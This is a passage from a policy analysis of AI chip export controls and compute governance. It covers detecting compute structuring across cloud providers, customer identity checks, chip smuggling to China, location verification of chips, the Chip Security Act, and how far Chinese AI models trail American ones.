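Dividing the work this way is called compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid a report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect it by sharing limited information. Each provider would verify its customers and report to a central body every job that might be training and exceeds about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the legal threshold. The reports would identify customers by code instead of name, and the central body would add up each customer's jobs across providers.

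Adding up a customer's operations can miss a training run if the customer moves a half-trained model from one provider to the next over several years. Seferis and Fist therefore also want a limit on computing speed, set so low that anyone staying under it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that limit is about 2,600 chips (2.9 million chip-days divided by 1,095 days). INF Tech's rented cluster, equal to about 5,200 H100s if its chips are B200s, would exceed the limit even though it is too small to train a leading model. Seferis and Fist accept that inspectors would have to look at a fair number of such harmless cases so that they miss fewer dangerous ones.

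Sites that train one model together also have to exchange updates, and providers meter that traffic. If a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each and the sites exchange all of them every ten seconds, each site would send more than 17,000 terabytes a day. Experiments on much smaller models have cut such traffic by a factor of 500, which would leave about 35 terabytes a day. Seferis and Fist think that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a visible pattern. Their view seems optimistic for a customer with thousands of chips, who might move as much data for ordinary reasons, such as loading video.

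The argument also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. That may be true of whole training runs, but many more companies can spare 3,200 chips. The central body can add up a customer's jobs only if it knows that they belong to the same customer. A customer could therefore hide the total by splitting the jobs among ten front companies with clean accounts, unless providers can trace who owns those companies.

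Splitting a training run across cloud providers to stay below a compute threshold gets harder as runs grow, so it is a more serious problem for runs just above the threshold than for the largest ones. To train a model the size of Grok 4 while staying below 10²⁶ operations at each provider, a developer would need at least six providers, each with about 27,000 chips available.

### Privacy, business secrets and cost

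Supporters of KYC rules point out that banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments without anyone regarding this as general surveillance. An identity check and a chip count reveal nothing about the content of a customer's work. But *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that forcing providers to open encrypted customer data, or to build the means of doing so, raises problems under the US Constitution's protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. A rule about how much computing a customer uses is therefore much safer legally than a rule about training data.

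Companies worry most about confidentiality. A competitor that knows the date and size of a training run can estimate when to expect a new model and how good it may be. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent chips to companies whose models compete with their own, so if providers shared these details with each other, they could harm the smaller companies and perhaps break antitrust law. It would be better for providers to send coded totals to a public body that does not sell AI.

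Allied governments have a similar worry about the United States. Allison and Triolo report that French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plan threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". The EU's highest court has struck down two successive agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. A US rule that required American providers to report on European customers could be challenged in the same court.

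The cost depends mostly on how many customers a provider has to check. The 2024 draft covered every foreign account, however small, and critics said this would burden the industry without stopping hackers, who can use false identities. With a threshold of 750 H100s, a small provider with 3,000 chips would never have more than four customers to check at a time, and a company with 300 chips would have none. Tan suggests starting with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing other customers when they exceed a threshold. This is cheap, but it does not help with front companies that nobody has identified yet.

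Banking is a useful comparison for identity checks and structuring, but it differs from cloud computing in several ways. Banks can see the amount of every payment and usually who receives it, while a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses but has to guess what it produced. A court can freeze stolen money after a bank reports it, but closing a customer's account does not recover a trained model that the customer has already downloaded, so a report is of little use unless it arrives before or during the training run. Most governments also want to stop terrorist financing, whereas some may want to attract AI companies by requiring fewer customer checks.

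### What a common allied standard could contain

Allies could agree on when to check a customer even if they disagree about which customers to refuse. A provider might verify who owns any customer, domestic or foreign, that rents more than about 750 H100s. It would report a coded total to its own government once a customer passed 10²⁴ operations in a year. A customer planning a run above 10²⁶ operations would have to notify a government before starting, and the provider would confirm that the customer had done so. The EU could keep its lower threshold for safety duties, because providers would already have checked customers' identities.

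Allison and Triolo propose that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. A French company using Amazon's cloud would report to the French government, and Amazon would only confirm that the report existed. This would meet much of the French objection. The allies would still need a rule for customers from outside the coalition, who could report to the government of the country where the data centre is located.

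Governments could also recognise each other's checks. If a Japanese provider had already traced a customer's owners, a German provider could rely on the result, which would save both sides money. But customers might then go to whichever country checked least carefully. To keep national rules consistent, Heim and colleagues suggest a body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The body would need to test whether each country has a law requiring the checks and how well providers apply them.

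Allies would also have to tell each other which cloud customers have been refused. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement already do this for some of the exports they refuse. A similar list for cloud customers should name the ultimate owner, because a refused company may apply again through a different subsidiary. It should also include the reason for each refusal, and customers should be able to challenge their entries, since classifiers and ownership searches will produce mistakes and a wrong entry could shut a company out of every allied cloud.

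The thresholds would need frequent changes as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that the European Commission can update the EU's threshold without the full legislative process. But each time a threshold is lowered, it covers more harmless customers, because ordinary companies are also buying more computing power every year.

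## Can governments verify where exported chips are?

Limits on chip exports and rentals are hard to enforce if governments do not know where the chips are. After a sale, officials have mostly relied on the seller's paperwork and an occasional visit to the buyer. Congress now wants exporters to provide better evidence, and Nvidia has started to demand some of that evidence from its foreign customers.

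### How many chips reach China illegally?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates rely on indirect evidence. CNAS researchers, working largely from reported cases, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. That range is too wide to show how well the controls work. Ten thousand H100s would take about four years to train a model the size of Grok 4, while 140,000 could do it in a little over a hundred days. In practice the chips would be scattered among many owners, so few could be used to train the same model.

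The Financial Times used contracts and company filings instead, and reported in July 2025 that dealers had sold at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in China over three months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Belfield's view from 2024 that most assessments found diversion "relatively small and insignificant". That is harder to believe now, although the newer figures are too rough to show whether smuggling is growing.

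Court cases provide firmer evidence, but about much smaller quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. In a larger case, which is still unproven, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of them. They did not charge Super Micro itself. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million that officials suspected contained Nvidia chips.

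### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought chips from Nvidia that US officials suspect it diverted to China. No public finding has confirmed this suspicion. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that both Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, which is a good reason for suspicion but does not show where the chips went. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) puts Megaspeed's contracts at $13.3 billion. Even if this figure is right, it measures business with Megaspeed rather than how many chips, if any, were smuggled.

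Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has changed his account of chip smuggling. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", and blamed leaks along a complicated supply chain. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. His acknowledgement ends the argument over whether smuggling happens, but it does not support any particular estimate of its size.

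Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Chips could have been smuggled even if Nvidia complied, because a seller's liability often depends on what it knew about the buyer. A Justice Department official has said there is no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

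Senators also asked about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He denied sharing sensitive information with her and said he did not believe she was a spy. Shepardson and Freifeld report that China denies the link.

### Registers, audits and inspections

The simplest check is a register of who bought each chip and where it should be. Every chip needs a unique identifier, and every resale, move, repair and disposal needs an entry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material and considers a register feasible in the near term. Few factories make advanced chips, so the manufacturer could create the first entry before a chip reached the market.

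A register contains only what companies report. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so it may know the first buyer but not later ones. Resellers would have to audit their customers and pass the results back. A government can also require this in a licence. The Commerce Department, for example, made its approvals of chip sales to G42 and Humain conditional on security and reporting requirements (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

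Inspectors can test the register without looking at every chip. Suppose a data centre should hold 5,000 GPUs, and 5% of them are missing. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips will find at least one missing with a probability of:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 1% are missing, the same sample has a 45% chance of revealing it, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to raise that chance to 95%. Inspections are therefore a good way to expose large losses, but they will often miss a few stolen servers. They require no new technology, and the taxonomy lists them among the measures governments could use today. But they take a lot of labour and show only which chips were there on the day of the visit.

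### What a signal's delay can prove

A chip can also provide evidence of its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server confirms that the signature belongs to the right chip and measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance over fibre is:

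(10 / 2) × 200 = 1,000 km

If the server is in Singapore, a chip within 1,000 km could be in Malaysia or parts of Indonesia, but not in mainland China. A cautious verifier might assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because no network can be faster. That raises the maximum distance to 1,500 km, which still excludes mainland China.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If signing takes 2 milliseconds and the cable is 25% longer than the direct route, a 10-millisecond reply comes from a chip about 640 km away. A slow reply therefore proves very little about location. A chip just across the strait in Johor might take 40 milliseconds to answer over a congested line. That delay would be consistent with a location in China but would not be evidence of one.

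More servers make the result more precise. If two servers 1,500 km apart each get a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area about 500 km wide and 1,300 km long. Determining which side of a border a chip is on requires servers nearby. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, so a server on that part of Taiwan's coast would have to get a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out the mainland.

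*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. For 100,000 chips, that is less than $10 each. The method is harder to fool than satellite positioning, but it depends on the secret key staying inside the chip.

Even a perfect result covers only one chip at one moment, and it does not reveal who is using the chip. If a chip does not respond, someone has to investigate why, because it may be in China, but it may also be broken, in a warehouse or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security.

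### Which technical measures are ready?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* grades 20 measures on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table shows its grades for the measures most relevant to exported chips and adds what each measure would require in practice.

| Measure | What it would do | What it requires | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Confirm that chips are at a site | Works with installed chips | Deployable now |
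| Analysis of trade data | Find unusual flows between countries | Works with installed chips | Deployable now |
| Chip register | Record each chip's owner and location | Works with installed chips, if owners report them | Near term |
| Delay-based location check | Limit how far a chip can be from a server | New software or firmware on chips with secure hardware, such as the H100 | Near term |
| Tamper-resistant location check | Do the same when the chip's owner is hostile | New chip design | Needs research |
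| Operation counter | Report how much computing a chip has done | New chip design for a secure version | Needs research |
| Expiring licence or off-switch | Slow or stop a chip without renewed permission | New chip design | Needs research, with severe political obstacles |
| Built-in limit on connections | Stop owners from joining chips into large clusters | New chip design | Speculative |

Hendrycks and colleagues also treat adding geolocation through firmware as a well-defined technical problem, easier than getting countries to enforce their controls and share reports of suspicious shipments.

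The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and a determined owner could interfere with them. A secure version might use 10,000 small blocks on each chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The blocks would take up little space, but the taxonomy cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If companies began in January 2027, governments could not rely on such counters until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

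Off-switches would take about as long. One proposal would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired, so a smuggled chip would become nearly useless once its owner could no longer renew the licence. Another would require permission from several governments before anyone could disable a chip, but no one has designed that arrangement in detail.

Imperfect verification can still be useful. The taxonomy argues that governments should aim for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors check. This is a sensible standard for a coalition because an inspector who finds signs of tampering has grounds to stop further sales.

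### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. In December of that year, Reuters reported that the tool could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia confirmed the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

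The tool was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence. These customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls.

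Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, equal to about 1.4% of the 7.4 million that Nvidia would make in 2026 alone, according to one forecast. The requirement fits the case of Megaspeed, a foreign company that rents out chips, but Nvidia's announcement does not extend it to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in how strictly it treats its customers, so a government might accept its data as evidence but should not let it decide alone which warnings to pursue.

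The Chip Security Act would make tracking chips a legal duty if Congress passed the defence bill, whose text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives an idea of how the Act could work. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. It could use software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The strictest option would make a GPU signal its location when it came online.

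The bill would limit the department to techniques feasible on the date of enactment, which probably means inspections and software, since the more ambitious hardware is years away. Its wording on exports and transfers also seems to exclude chips already abroad that stay with the same user. If the December text kept the one-year deadline and became law that month, the requirement could start as late as December 2027, about six months before the bill's 18-month ban on Blackwell sales to China could expire.

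Rehman objects that "periodic" audits give a dishonest company time to prepare, and argues for random or short-notice visits. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound. The calculation for sampling also depends on surprise, because choosing serial numbers at random is of little use if the site knows weeks ahead when the inspector will come. The bill's wording does not rule out surprise inspections, so the Commerce Department could require them in its regulations.

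### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. Nvidia did not put this in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. Still, Nvidia now requires some customers to verify where their chips are, so the industry cannot easily argue that every form of tracking is infeasible, though it has a better case against a requirement for new hardware.

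Companies may also worry that a tracking system would expose where they keep their chips and how many they have, which could help an attacker choose a target. Some proposed designs would reduce this risk by reporting only whether a chip is in a permitted country, without revealing its exact location or its owner's name. Officials would then have less information when a check fails, so they would still need a way to trace the owner in suspicious cases. Sastry and colleagues warn that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a chip register, which is a reason to limit who can search it and to record every search.

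Security flaws are a greater danger. Software on hundreds of thousands of valuable chips would attract hackers and intelligence agencies, and one mistake could affect every chip. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that built-in backdoors and off-switches would create weaknesses for hostile actors to exploit. This is a strong argument against off-switches but a weaker one against location checks, which don't need the ability to stop the chip or read its data. Outside experts would need to examine the code to confirm that it can't do either.

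China raised the same concern as a buyer. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Chinese officials have reason to discourage purchases from a foreign rival, but buyers in friendly countries might also hesitate if Washington could one day switch off their data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nuclear inspectors work with the consent of states and cannot disable a reactor remotely. A coalition could make tracking easier to accept by publishing exactly what the software sends and by ruling out remote shutdown, though this would mean giving up a powerful sanction that is not yet available.

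### Who would do the checking?

Location data is useful only if someone acts on it. Suppose 2% of 100,000 tracked chips fail to respond to location checks for a week. Officials would have 2,000 cases to investigate, most of them probably with innocent explanations. If those chips were spread over 200 sites, one officer making four visits a week would need about a year to visit every site.

BIS has few people for this work. CNAS researchers reported in 2023 that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the agency's budget from about $191 million in 2025 to about $235 million for 2026, but this must cover licensing and enforcement for every dual-use product. David Peters, who leads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress in February 2026 that the United States was stepping up efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg's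 *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Senators want to know more about the administration's part in this, and their committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

Unlike BIS, allied customs services can open crates at the port, compare import declarations with the goods and search warehouses under their own law. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or trans-ship advanced American AI chips, which gives its officials a record of chips leaving the country as well as arriving.

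Shared records would help governments detect missing chips. If a country's customs service recorded 100,000 GPUs arriving and 20,000 leaving, 80,000 should still be in the country. If data centres reported 65,000 and distributors had 5,000 in stock, officials would have to find the other 10,000. The gap might be due to late paperwork, but inspectors would still know where to look first.

Ordinary trade statistics are too coarse for this calculation. The customs code for integrated circuits covers everything from AI processors to the chips in washing machines, and an AI chip often crosses a border inside a server, which has a different code. Customs forms would need to list the model and serial number of each AI chip, and governments would need agreements that let them share what is usually confidential business information. Otherwise, officials in Singapore and Malaysia could hold records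 of the same server and be unable to tell that the records match.

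## Have the controls slowed China's AI development?

The controls are meant to work in steps. If China can buy fewer chipmaking machines and chips, it should have less computing power, which should make its AI models weaker and reduce what its military and economy gain from AI. The evidence gets thinner at each step. China has fewer and worse chips than it wants and a small share of the world's AI computing power. But its best models are just months behind the American ones, and hardly anyone has measured the effect on military or economic strength.

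### Huawei's chips

The restrictions on lithography have had the clearest effect. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes Huawei's processors with repeated DUV exposures, partly on equipment that Chinese firms stockpiled before the rules tightened. Epoch AI puts N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, and SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser than N+3. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

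There is no reliable public figure for SMIC's yield. Epoch AI illustrates the problem by supposing that 70% of Huawei's phone processors, which measure 137 square millimetres, have no defects. Because defects land at random, a larger die is more likely to contain one:

yield = 0.7ⁿ, where n = die area / 137

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 had dies of about 665 square millimetres, which would give a yield of 18%. Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres for its new Ascend 950, probably to raise the yield, which would be 35% at that size. The drawback is that each chip has less silicon.

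The most powerful version of the chip, the Ascend 950DT, can read its memory about as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but performs half as many 8-bit operations per second. Under Huawei's published schedule, its first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, from late 2024, would arrive in late 2028.

Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI reached the 2026 figure by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source:

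| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Measured by arithmetic speed, these chips equal about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output equals 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. The split between the four rows is uncertain, especially for smuggled memory, which Epoch AI inferred from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But the total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. If Huawei accounts for 80% of China's AI chip output, as Epoch AI assumes, the country as a whole will make about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

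The table also shows how the HBM restrictions have changed what Huawei makes. Half of its chips have no HBM, which limits them mainly to the first stage of answering a question, when the model reads the prompt. About another third depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of it to run out this year. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Even so, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. On an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory in 2030, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, which is still less than Nvidia is making now.

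### China's total computing power

Estimates of China's AI computing power differ partly because they count different things. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports official Chinese figures that put the country's capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a method for tracing where chips end up using customs records and production data, and finds that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% to the United States.

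Chinese companies also use chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's computing power, or roughly 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million for the end of 2026, according to the South Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). The two totals are compatible if they refer to different dates, because the world's supply is growing fast.

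IFP estimates that 24% of the 4.6 million H100 equivalents are rented abroad and 22%, or about a million chips, are smuggled. Its smuggling figure is within the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million by the end of 2025 given in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Without rented and smuggled chips, China would have about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, so gaps in the controls have almost doubled its computing power.

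The November 2026 rule on rentals should close part of this gap. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for such projects. Before the rule, IFP expected China's total to reach 8.8 million chips by the end of 2027, 2.8 million of them rented. If the rule ended every rental and nothing else changed, China would have 6 million, about 30% more than it has now, so its computing power would still grow, but much more slowly than IFP had forecast.

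China's chips are also spread over many sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the American data centre that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. At the efficiency assumed earlier for Nvidia chips, the Huawei site would take about six months to train a model the size of Grok 4, and it would probably take longer because Huawei's software is less mature.

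### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most comparisons look at open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the best of these are Chinese. They measure how long ago a closed American model first reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis and finds that the best open-weight model in June 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind. Epoch AI's general index showed an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, a difference in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

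The gap is wider in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for earlier models.

Public tests may understate how far behind the trailing models are, because developers can train on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. All these measurements also leave out unreleased models.

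The trend weakens the case for the controls. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index shrank from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. Over the same period, the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment. If the controls were slowing Chinese models, other factors more than offset the effect.

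There is better evidence that shortages have delayed particular models. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers helping on site, and went back to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent announced a delay to its next model in November, which an analyst at Counterpoint Research attributed to the chip controls. 정 adds that Z.ai was having trouble with GLM-5.5, due the same month, and that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to foreign chips.

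The new rental rule can hardly have caused all of this, since it had only just taken effect. Companies may also find it convenient to blame a foreign government for a late product. But Moonshot's forecast can be tested, because if it is right, the gap in scores should start to widen in 2027.

### Why the gap in models is so small

With about seven times as much computing power in the United States as in China, a gap of three to seven months looks surprisingly small. Efficiency gains explain some of it. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of f each year, a developer with a seventh of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model after:

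t = log 7 / log f years

With Barnett's range for f of 3 to 60, that is about 6 to 21 months. The measured gaps are near or below the low end of this range, so general progress in efficiency is probably not the whole explanation.

Chinese developers have also had to work harder on efficiency. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, describes how they relaxed some accuracy requirements to make models faster and cheaper. This lets them do more with each chip, but American companies can copy the methods Chinese developers publish and use them on many more chips.

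Distillation helps the follower more than the leader. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Suppose it collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) each and uses them to train a model that applies 50 billion parameters to each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁹) = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

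One H100 could do this in less than three weeks. Training Grok 4 took almost a million times as many operations. The developer still needs a reasonably good model to start from, but it can skip much of the trial and error that produced the stronger model's skills. Part of a Chinese model's score may therefore come from American computing power, which makes the score a poor measure of what China could do alone.

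The US government said in a White House memorandum of April 2026 that Chinese companies are distilling American models on an industrial scale, and Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax, among others, of distilling its models (CNAS, 2026). US officials have warned that some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections (International Business Times, *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models*, 2026). Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. Chip controls do little to stop it, because it requires access to a model and very few chips. It works only while there is a stronger model to copy, so it cannot easily put China in the lead.

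The most important reason may be that training one model takes only a small part of a country's computing power. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 145,000 H100s for a hundred days, or 3% of IFP's total for China. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that companies other than the leading AI developers use most of the chips in the United States. A sevenfold gap in computing power between the two countries therefore need not mean an equally large gap between the training runs of Moonshot and OpenAI.

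A company that is short of chips can put most of them into one training run by trying fewer experiments, releasing models less often and serving fewer customers. These cuts don't lower the score of the model it does release. Open weights also reduce the cost of serving customers, because others can run the model on their own machines. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American computing infrastructure is helping Chinese models spread in this way.

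### Military and economic effects

If the chip shortage limits how many people can use Chinese AI more than it limits the quality of the models, it should reduce sales. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace only in 2028, EconoTimes reports. Both are consistent with a chip shortage, but Chinese companies also give away many of their models, which could lower their revenue too.

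Revenue may not measure what China wants from AI. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies care more about efficient models, wide adoption and the use of AI in the physical world than about being first to build the most advanced systems. He attributed this partly to limited computing power and capital, and partly to government priorities. A factory robot can work well with a year-old model, so the controls may have little effect on some of the uses China values most.

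There is no public evidence that the controls have made China's armed forces weaker. CNAS argues that China uses civilian AI to support its military and works with Russia on military AI. That is a reason to worry about Chinese models, but it doesn't show what the controls have achieved. Many military uses need only a moderately good model and a few chips. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the Chinese model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

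A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI systems begin to do most AI research. A country with seven times as many chips could then run many more automated researchers, and its lead might grow without limit. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by a research firm that specialises in China, identifies this prospect as the central point of disagreement in US policy. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think a decisive moment may be close. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees self-improving AI as an ordinary step in AI development.

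### What would China have without the controls?

Nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed without the controls, and the present gap does not measure their effect because it also has other causes. SMIC was behind TSMC before 2022, Chinese AI companies have less access to finance than American ones, and HBM is scarce everywhere. Still, China's industry would probably have grown much faster if it could have bought EUV machines and Blackwell chips.

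Some researchers have instead estimated what a change of policy would do. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Since an H200 does as many calculations per second as an H100, those exports would increase IFP's total for China by about 65%. IFP argued before the H200 rule that such sales would let Chinese companies build supercomputers close to the best American ones, at a cost about 50% higher. Both calculations assume that China would buy the chips. It bought very few H200s after the United States allowed sales, so the calculations describe what China could gain if its government changed its mind.

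Rhodium Group compares two policies up to 2030. In one, the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces strict limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The results depend heavily on how quickly China expands its own chip production:

| US policy | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US advantage in 2030 if it grows quickly |
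|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American clouds | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

The figures compare computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. They are scenarios rather than forecasts, and Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled mix of the two policies. In the scenarios, strict controls have a large effect if Chinese chip production stays weak and a much smaller one if it does not.

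### Do controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

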